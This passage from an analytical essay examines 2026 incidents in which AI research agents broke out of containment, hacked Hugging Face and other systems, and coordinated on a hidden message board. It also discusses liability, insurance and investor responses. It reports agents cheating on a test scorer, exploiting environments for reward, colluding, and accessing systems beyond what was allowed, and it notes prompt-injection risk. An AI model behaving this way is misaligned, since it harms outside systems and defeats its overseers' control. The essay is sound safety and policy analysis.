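Barkett and colleagues accept the premise but think it makes matters worse. When there is no mature standard, industry practice becomes the baseline, and something that would look reckless in an older industry passes as normal. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because a critic could call almost any common practice deviant by comparing it with a standard that doesn't exist yet. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry it covered, but researchers usually look for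 normalization after something has gone wrong. Barkett and colleagues concede that their own cases can't show how often it ends in disaster.

The concept is more useful when an organization has set a rule for itself, as OpenAI had. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company had turned off internet access and communication between agents in many of its training environments. An agent that used either in those environments broke the company's own rule, whatever the rest of the industry thought. On May 26, one of its agents reached the internet without permission. Two days later, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its safety practices fit new legal requirements.

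The legal standard was less clear. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But that duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

### The break-ins

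In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models found ways around their restrictions, reached the internet, and left notes for one another in an internal system for storing software.

In July, OpenAI gave agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which they had to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It used fewer safeguards than it does for its public products because it wanted to learn what the models were capable of. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had ever solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

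(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that got stuck looked for help outside the test. Between July 10 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

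When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. After an alert on July 19, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on July 21.

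OpenAI then invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behavior. After six days at the company, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating and feared that the scorer would detect it. OpenAI later established that its version of the scorer did not run the check they feared, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

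Anthropic then reported four break-ins by its own models between July 30 and September 9, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. In *Agentic containment escapes*, Kennedy (2026) distinguishes these incidents from OpenAI's because staff had connected these models to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but it still judged their behavior a failure because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

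More of OpenAI's incidents became public in the autumn. Kennedy lists agents that obtained unpublished information from an Australian government statistics service, used a German wiki as another message board and uploaded malicious packages to RubyGems, a site that distributes software. None of the break-ins seems to have been a catastrophic failure for its victims, and for society they were closer to near misses.

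### Known and discounted, or simply missed

OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Whether normalization explains the delay depends on whether staff noticed those signals and decided they were acceptable. Better monitoring might help if nobody noticed them, but it would not help if staff were discounting the warnings they already had.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who noticed at the time | What happened next |
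|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site | Apparently nobody | An outside researcher found the probing in September |
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and some agents reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team | The significance did not reach the people who handled the July outage |
| June 27 | A security alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff | They let the test continue |
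| July 4–8 | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage | OpenAI's security team | It repaired the system, and testing resumed |
| July 19 | Unusual use of credentials | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the break-in |

The probing in May was missed, and an organization can't normalize something it hasn't seen. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered it four months later and told Reuters that catching it in May could have prevented the July attack (*OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, Claims Journal, 2026). He may be right, although neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that the two were connected.

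The internal team's observations in late May are harder to classify. Someone at OpenAI knew that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people in charge of the response in July did not know how much this mattered. Barkett and colleagues call this structural secrecy, meaning that the ordinary division of work keeps information from the people who could act on it. They count it among the causes of normalization, along with pressure to keep up production, false confidence from past success and weak independent oversight. But it can also cause an accident without normalization, because people who lack the information cannot knowingly accept the risk.

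The decision on June 27 is the best candidate for normalization of deviance. A monitoring tool raised an alert, staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and they decided the test could go on. That resembles the second step of the O-ring cycle, but Axios does not report why they decided this. They had begun to normalize the behavior if they thought agents often did such things and nothing came of it. If they believed the agents could not get out, they had made an ordinary error about the system's defenses.

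The staff did have reasons to find odd behavior unremarkable. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. During one training run, OpenAI's agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and some received high scores for tasks they completed that way. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original and copied it. Training makes highly scored behavior more common, so the violations could become routine for the agents before anyone at OpenAI had approved them.

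The repair in early July resembles NASA's putty. OpenAI fixed the outage, closed one route and removed some exposed credentials. It had rebuilt the storage system by July 8, and agents set up a new message board that day.

Accounts differ on how much the company understood when testing resumed. SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026), which covers an August talk by two OpenAI researchers, reports that the company discovered the message board in early July and shut it down. Fortune (2026) reports that the company revoked the agents' ability to post. In its later report, OpenAI describes the loss of the old messages as a side effect of the repair and adds that staff had not yet understood the wider implications. If the team knew that agents had built a secret channel, removed it and immediately restarted the same test, it would have been much closer to normalization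 of deviance than if it thought it was fixing an overloaded server.

METR's investigation can't resolve this because OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were outside the agreed scope, and nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13 (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

On the public evidence, OpenAI mostly failed to notice the danger or to pass on what it had noticed, and on at least one occasion it saw a serious warning and carried on. This happened over about two months, whereas NASA's baseline shifted over many flights and several years, so OpenAI may at most have been at an early stage of the same process. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google look more like mistakes in setting up a test, but three companies making similar mistakes in the same year suggests that nobody had regarded connecting powerful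 agents to the wrong network as an emergency.

### Who responded, and to what

Outsiders forced much of the response. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, and Claims Journal reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of the later incidents only after others made them public. OpenAI's staff learned that its agents had attacked RubyGems when the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the evidence.

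| 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused its largest planned training run and tightened containment | The break-in and, separately, the abilities of its next model |
| August | Alabama's attorney general | Sent OpenAI a subpoena | The break-in |
| September | Heads of leading AI companies | Called for slower development | The danger of cyberattacks by agents, among other concerns |
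| September 20 – October 1 | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| October | Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible violations of consumer protection law |
| November | California | Sued OpenAI | The break-in |
| November | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Proposed a law for the leading developers | The pace of AI development |

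OpenAI attributes its August measures to both the break-in and the growing capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company halted the training run while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its safety rules. Given Astra's growing capabilities, OpenAI might have tightened some of its controls that summer even without the break-in.

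The second pause directly followed an incident. OpenAI describes it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), along with several new rules. The company no longer gives its most advanced models live internet access during training. It can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

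The 35 seconds would not have helped on June 27, when staff had been warned and chose not to stop. The required reviews address that problem more directly because they change who bears the burden of proof. Barkett and colleagues argue that the decisive shift at NASA came when engineers had to prove a launch unsafe to prevent it, instead of managers having to prove it safe. In June, the test continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. A review that a model must pass before it moves on puts the burden back on the people who want to proceed, if the reviewers can refuse.

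State governments moved faster than the federal one. Fifteen states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents before Alabama sent its subpoena. California's suit, filed on November 16, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so a court may end up considering what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is less closely tied to the break-ins, since the agency reportedly asked for documents about privacy policies as well as safety incidents.

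Several industry leaders wanted new rules. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other developers whether or not the government supports them.

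Sacks has a point, since rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from smaller rivals. But that is more a reason for the government to write the rules itself than to have no rules.

### A warning that worked, or one people got used to

OpenAI calls the July break-in a "warning shot". An optimist would say the warning worked, because a company found a dangerous weakness before it led to catastrophe and stopped to repair it. A pessimist would reply that each disclosure made the next one less surprising, until people saw it as normal for agents to break into computers.

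The American political scientist Thomas Birkland studied which disasters lead to new policies. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or a sign of greater possible harm. Its damage is concentrated in one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. The July break-in fits this definition quite well. The later ones fit it less well, because break-ins stop being rare after the fourth or fifth disclosure.

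Even a large focusing event does not guarantee a new law. Birkland found that Congress discussed how to prevent damage more after earthquakes than after hurricanes. Scientists and engineers had organized around earthquakes and had proposals ready, while hearings after hurricanes focused more on relief for the victims. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing about oil spill legislation for over a decade. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

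AI resembles earthquakes in this respect. METR wants companies to log their incidents and investigate the worst ones, Hugging Face's chief executive wants a law that makes them publish records of what their agents did, and Amodei has a plan for legislation. But the break-ins produced no pictures like those of oil-covered birds in Alaska, and the White House was unsympathetic. Even with those pictures, the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months to become law. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, which is too soon to conclude that no federal law will follow.

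The lack of alarm about later incidents is also weaker evidence of normalization than it seems, because people may have already learned what they needed to from the first. In the earlier example of a developer whose agents people believed to be well contained, one break-in raised the expected frequency roughly 80-fold, to about once in 11,000 tasks. If the developer then runs another 1,000 tasks and reports a second break-in, people should be almost certain that the agents are badly contained, but the expected frequency rises by only about 10%, to once in 10,000.

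A better sign of normalization is what people do about a danger once it no longer surprises them. The evidence from OpenAI is fairly encouraging. In June, staff let the test continue after learning that agents had got around their restrictions. In September, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days after a model gained limited internet access. The events may have differed in ways that justified different responses, but the company seems to have become quicker to stop, whereas normalization would have made it slower.

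Barkett and colleagues suggest a broader test. A company that is learning would change its safety policies in response to new information about safety, while one that is normalizing deviance would loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. By this test, both of OpenAI's pauses look like learning. It is less clear why the pauses ended, since a company may restart training because the repairs are finished, because a competitor is getting ahead, or for both reasons.

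OpenAI also made these changes while prosecutors, journalists and independent researchers were watching it closely. Businesses, which kept buying AI much as before, put much less pressure on it. If outside scrutiny explains the new caution, OpenAI may become less cautious when that scrutiny fades.

NASA's history gives some grounds for pessimism. After Challenger, seven deaths and a presidential commission's findings gave it strong reasons to change. But in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven astronauts after a piece of foam struck the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the likely cause, saying "We were comfortable with it". Vaughan observes that someone in the same job could have said the same about O-ring erosion before Challenger.

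AI developers will therefore probably keep their agents under tighter control for the next year or so, while lawsuits continue and outsiders are still finding old incidents. The new rules are more likely to weaken after a long period without a break-in. Somebody will propose restoring internet access for one kind of training, arguing that nothing has gone wrong since the ban. The proposal may be right, but the quiet period will be poor evidence for it, because the agents will have lacked the access that made the break-ins possible.

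## Who pays: liability, insurance and investors

Outside scrutiny of AI companies will fade sooner or later, but a company that must pay for the damage its agents do will still have a reason to be careful. However, much of the damage falls on people who had no say in how the agents were used, so those who did have a say can look far more tolerant of catastrophic failure than they are.

### Bearing a tenth of the loss

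Suppose the agent that is worth $2 a task to its user still fails once in 100,000 tasks, but each failure destroys $300,000 instead of $100,000. The expected loss rises from $1 to $3 a task, which is $1 more than the agent is worth, so nobody who bore the whole loss would want it. But if the user bears only a tenth of the loss and their customers bear the rest, the user expects to lose 30 cents a task and comes out $1.70 ahead.

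A user who bore the whole loss from a failure would give up the agent if it failed more than once in 150,000 tasks, while an equally cautious user who bore only a tenth of the loss would keep it until it failed more than once in 15,000.

Courts can correct this by making the user compensate the customers, but how well that works depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the user pays whenever the agent causes the harm, so they face the full $3 and have to find a safer agent or stop. Under a negligence rule, the user pays only if the victim proves that the user failed to take reasonable care. A user who keeps backups and follows normal practice therefore owes nothing for the remaining failures and has no financial reason to run fewer tasks.

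Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A negligence rule can therefore make people use agents more carefully without changing how much they use them.

### Where liability fails

Even strict liability has little effect on someone who can't pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it ignores the part of any possible loss above that amount. As a result, it takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because the insurance would mostly protect its victims.

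| User of the agent with $300,000 failures | Expected loss to the user per task | User's net gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Not liable to customers | $0.30 | $1.70 |
| Liable for everything | $3.00 | −$1.00 |
| Liable for everything, but owns only $60,000 | $0.60 | $1.40 |
| Liable for everything, but customers trace only half of the failures | $1.65 | $0.35 |

In both of the last two cases the user keeps a harmful agent, although the law makes them fully liable on paper.

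Losses can be hard to trace when an agent leaks personal data. A fraudster might use the data two years later, and the victim could have given the same details to a dozen companies. Even when everyone knows which agent failed, several firms may have contributed. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that companies often use human review to protect themselves, since a required approval gives them an employee to blame. After the Kiro outage, Amazon attributed the failure to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The permissions were a real cause, but so was the agent's decision to delete and rebuild a live system. Blaming the reviewer is especially unfair when most reviewers would have missed the problem, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands.

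Contracts can also move the loss to whoever is least able to prevent it. Suppose the developer could halve the failure rate by spending 50 cents a task, which would prevent $1.50 of expected harm. If its contract limits its liability to the fees a user pays, the change would save it almost nothing in damages. Users might pay 50 cents more for the safer agent if they bore the losses and could tell which agent was safer. But most users can't tell, and most of the loss falls on customers who never signed the contract.

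Large buyers can sometimes push risk back to the developer. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in the prospectus for its share offering. These are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. A small business that accepts standard terms lacks that bargaining power.

### The law in December 2026

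In the United States, negligence is still the main legal route to compensation for someone harmed by an agent. Weil thinks a developer that had done the usual safety training and testing would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. California's suit against OpenAI may show how much a court expects of a developer that received warnings.

Companies have had less success blaming the machine. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Medsker and Virmani point out that Moffatt's case was unusually simple, with one victim,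 one cause and a small loss.

The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. Medsker and Virmani report that a proposal to simplify EU rules has also pushed serious enforcement of the AI Act back to 2027–2028. But the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. EU countries have until that date to write it into national law, and some may well be late.

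The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. Companies can't use a contract to avoid this liability to the victim.

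The directive would still not have helped PocketOS or the car rental companies that lost access to their bookings, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A family may have a claim if an agent deletes its photographs, but a company that loses its customer records has to rely on its contract. So the directive will probably matter more for robotaxis, medical software and household assistants than for the coding agents behind the deletions reported so far.

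### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Lawmakers also have to choose whether to regulate the developer of a model or the firm that adapts it for a particular job. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to show how regulating the adapting firm can reduce safety, even though that firm knows how customers will use the product.

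In the simplest version of their model, a creator first brings a product to some level of safety, and an adapter may then raise it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split and every other parameter set to 1, their profits are

creator's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety added by the creator)²

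adapter's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety added by the adapter)²

With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the adapter to reach at least 0.4. The creator realizes that the adapter must meet this standard to sell anything, so it stops investing in safety, and the adapter provides the full 0.4 and no more.

| Minimum safety required | Added by creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
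|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the adapter only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 from the adapter only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the creator and 1.0 from the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak standard cuts safety by a fifth. A standard of 0.6 raises safety but leaves the adapter with nothing. When the regulator sets suitable standards for both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Both firms would have liked to make this bargain themselves, but without a regulator the adapter would gain by adding less safety than it promised, and the creator knows this.

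Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak standard backfires. The result depends on the creator already investing in safety, which it does because customers pay for it. Buyers of real agents can hardly tell how safe an agent is, so a creator may invest less in safety and have less to cut. Creators also care about their reputations, and a catastrophe at one adapter could lose them customers everywhere.

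The model is about safety standards, but a rule that made only the company using an agent liable could have a similar effect on the developer. The EU directive partly avoids this by letting victims claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product.

### Punishing a near miss

None of these rules deals with a disaster too large for any company to pay for. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust its insurance. Weil observes that beyond this point the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. A severe enough disaster might also leave no working courts to hear the victims' claims.

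Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting some of the damages in advance. When an AI system does a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would make the company compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it took. Weil imagines an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough people for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The case shows that the system will deceive people, which neither its developer nor the drug company wanted. A more capable system with the same flaw might have hidden it until it could do far more damage.

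The charge should depend on how many such warnings courts can expect before a catastrophe:

punitive damages per case = expected uninsurable harm / expected number of warning cases

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a company can pay at most $100 billion. If there are 1,000 warning cases for every catastrophe, the charge for each is $10 billion, which the company can afford. If there are only ten, the charge should be $1 trillion, but the company can pay only a tenth of that, so it still ignores nine-tenths of the risk. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if warnings are rare, and suggests that governments might then need to approve AI models as they approve drugs.

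He would combine punitive damages with strict liability because he considers developing advanced AI abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the proposal, also calls for compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to convince an insurer to provide coverage before going ahead.

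American courts can't do all this under current law. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the change would affect all of tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It also expresses doubt that courts could identify which small harms go with which large risks, or that such erratic charges would make companies more careful.

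The estimates look like the hardest part. Suppose an agent breaks into a company and a court awards the company damages. If the judge thinks one such break-in in 1,000 leads to a $10 trillion catastrophe, the extra charge is $10 billion. If the judge thinks it is one in 10,000, the extra charge is $1 billion. Nobody can currently say which estimate is closer, and juries in different states would probably disagree by more than a factor of ten.

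Another problem is that developers could train their systems to avoid the small harms that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil accepts that this could happen, and proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that preventing the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. This is the right principle, but courts would have to estimate yet another quantity to apply it.

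*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a price based on their risk. Setting that price requires the same uncertain probabilities, but one agency with access to the models could revise it every year, whereas a court can act only after someone is harmed. Politicians might, however, set the price too low. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public covering the losses while companies keep the profits. It suggests copying the layers of nuclear insurance, in which private insurers pay first, national funds pay next and governments jointly guarantee the rest.

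Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) disputes this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He is right that developers know more about their systems than regulators do. But his case depends, as he acknowledges, on frequent and informative warnings. Nobody can guarantee those, so liability alone is a poor defense against the worst disasters.

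### What insurers will cover

Courts act after an accident, whereas an insurer has to judge beforehand how dangerous a customer is. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues from the history of nuclear power that insurers can act almost as regulators when losses are rare and very large. They have money at stake, so they pay for research into the risk and demand safer designs. Trout does not expect insurers to replace government regulation.

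So far, many insurers have been trying to avoid covering harm from AI. Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm arising from generative AI to general liability policies. The wording comes from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. W. R. Berkley filed a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including the one that protects a company's directors. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists similar filings by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others.

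Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations on which insurers had taken a public position, 52.7% were covered, 19.7% were excluded and 27.5% were "silent", meaning the policy neither clearly covers the loss nor excludes it. The share covered is an upper limit because it is based largely on what insurers advertise, and insurers may read their contracts more narrowly when a customer files a claim.

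Specialist insurers have begun to sell the cover that others are removing:

| Product | Main risk | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures by agents | $50 million of cover, tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| Armilla | AI errors, such as invented facts | Limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| Munich Re aiSure | A model that performs worse than its seller promised | Backs the seller's guarantee to customers; available since 2018 |
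| Apollo ibott | Autonomous systems | Includes a program for Uber's autonomous vehicles, announced in March 2026 |

AIUC's audit is the clearest example of an insurer influencing how companies run agents. A company that wants coverage has to open its systems to inspection before anything goes wrong. AIUC has an incentive to pass companies because it sells them policies, but it loses money if it passes too many risky ones.

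Insurers could go further. Willison, the programmer who warned about prompt injection, says an agent has the "lethal trifecta" if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. An attacker who controls the content can make such an agent leak the data. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three abilities before buying insurance, and think insurers should consider this combination when deciding whom to cover. They found no public product that appeared to price it directly. A discount for removing an agent's access to the outside world would give finance directors a reason to limit autonomy, even if they didn't know about prompt injection.

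An exclusion may have the same effect more bluntly. A hospital whose policy no longer covers AI has a lot to lose, so it will probably buy special cover or restrict its agents rather than bear the risk itself. A start-up with $60,000 in the bank may carry on uninsured because it has little to lose.

Insurers have more trouble when many losses happen at once. Suppose one insurer covers all 10,000 users of the original $2 agent, whose failures cost $100,000 each. If failures are independent, the insurer should expect about 1,000 claims a year and will almost never receive more than 1,100. A premium of $11,000 from each user, $110 million in all, would cover the claims in almost any year.

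Now suppose that half of the expected loss comes from a defect in the shared model, which strikes every user at once about once every 20 years. The average is the same:

500 × $100,000 + (1 / 20) × 10,000 × $100,000 = $100 million

But in the year the defect strikes, the insurer owes about $1.05 billion, nearly ten times what it collected. Selling more policies makes losses in ordinary years more predictable but increases the loss in a year like this. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not easily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many customers at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this kind of loss across an insurer's customers.

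Anthropic made much the same admission to investors in October 2026. It warned in its prospectus that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company added that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers reports, and that sum is tiny compared with the cost of the disasters described in the prospectus.

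### Whether customers and investors punish failure

Even without a lawsuit or an insurance claim, a failure could hurt a company if customers left and its shares fell. The best recent test came on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The failure did not involve an AI agent, but it resembles the shared defect that insurers fear. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of that amount.

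Economists measure the market's reaction to such news with an event study, which compares a share's return with what it would probably have been otherwise:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% on the day of the outage, while the American market fell by less than 1%. By early August the shares were more than a third below their price before the outage, which took roughly $30 billion off the company's value. A weak market caused some of that fall, but investors clearly also feared that customers would leave.

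Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed. In the following quarters, the company reported retaining about 97% of its subscription revenue, only slightly less than before, and its shares recovered their losses within about six months. It had given customers extra products to keep them. Replacing security software across thousands of computers is also slow and risky, and a customer may have thought CrowdStrike would now be more careful than its rivals.

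Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at more than $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited what it owed, but in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed much of the case to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence. Passengers, who had never chosen CrowdStrike, also sued, but a federal judge dismissed their case because of a law that restricts state-law claims over airline services.

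CrowdStrike's recovery is not unusual. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that companies' shares fell significantly on the day they announced a data breach, but that the effect was no longer statistically significant within days. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found a larger fall, of about 2.1% over two days. Both studies are old, and neither measures the harm to the people whose data leaked, so they can't show whether the fall in share price was proportionate to that harm.

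Anthropic's share offering, which followed the disclosure of its four break-ins, is weaker evidence, though it concerns agents directly. About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October cover risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company warned that AI systems might take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention" and admitted that its safeguards were incomplete.

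Investors bought the shares anyway, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion on November 19 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

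The break-ins didn't stop people from investing, but they may have lowered the price. An event study can't test this because it requires a price from before the news, when Anthropic's shares had never traded publicly. The 17% rise shows only that buyers valued the company above the offer price, which already reflected the break-ins. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reports that the company's value of more than $1.3 trillion was well below the $2 trillion some had expected. He blames the poor timing on a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and worries about debt and data centers, so the shortfall can't be attributed to fear of agents. Now that the shares trade publicly, the next serious incident will allow a much better test.

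Even perfectly informed shareholders would not count the whole risk to society, which is the judgment-proof problem again on a much larger scale. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would make a $1.3 trillion company worthless. Shareholders should expect to lose $13 billion a year, whether the catastrophe would cost everyone else $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

Still, $13 billion a year would pay for a great deal of safety work, and a start-up with the same technology would have far less to lose. Liability is therefore most likely to restrain large companies whose agents cause losses that victims can trace, such as a robotaxi injury or a break-in with an identifiable culprit. Businesses that need insurance will probably face more audits and limits on what their agents can access, especially as insurers add exclusions when policies renew. Small firms with few assets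 will have much less reason to hold back, and customers harmed by their agents may be unable to recover their losses.

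## When failures lead to safer designs

After a company pays for an accident, it still has to change its product to make anyone safer. Aircraft makers have often changed their designs after crashes, and stock markets added safeguards after two major failures of automated trading. Regulators could require changes in both industries, but they have little comparable power over most software agents.

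### The optimistic argument

People who expect accidents to make agents safer reason roughly as follows:

1. A dangerous agent is less useful than a safe one, so fewer people will want it.
2. If it causes a serious accident anyway, buyers, courts and regulators will punish its developer.
3. Developers can foresee this, so they will fix a dangerous agent or withhold it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes this case before criticizing it. He argues that if engineers had never learned to build reliable planes, there would be few crashes because hardly anyone would fly. Similarly, a company whose cleaning robots sometimes killed cats would struggle to sell them. He also cites estimates that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders.

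The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic than Carlsmith. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that companies will be slow to use AI where mistakes have serious consequences, and will give it important work only after it has done minor work well. For example, if a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

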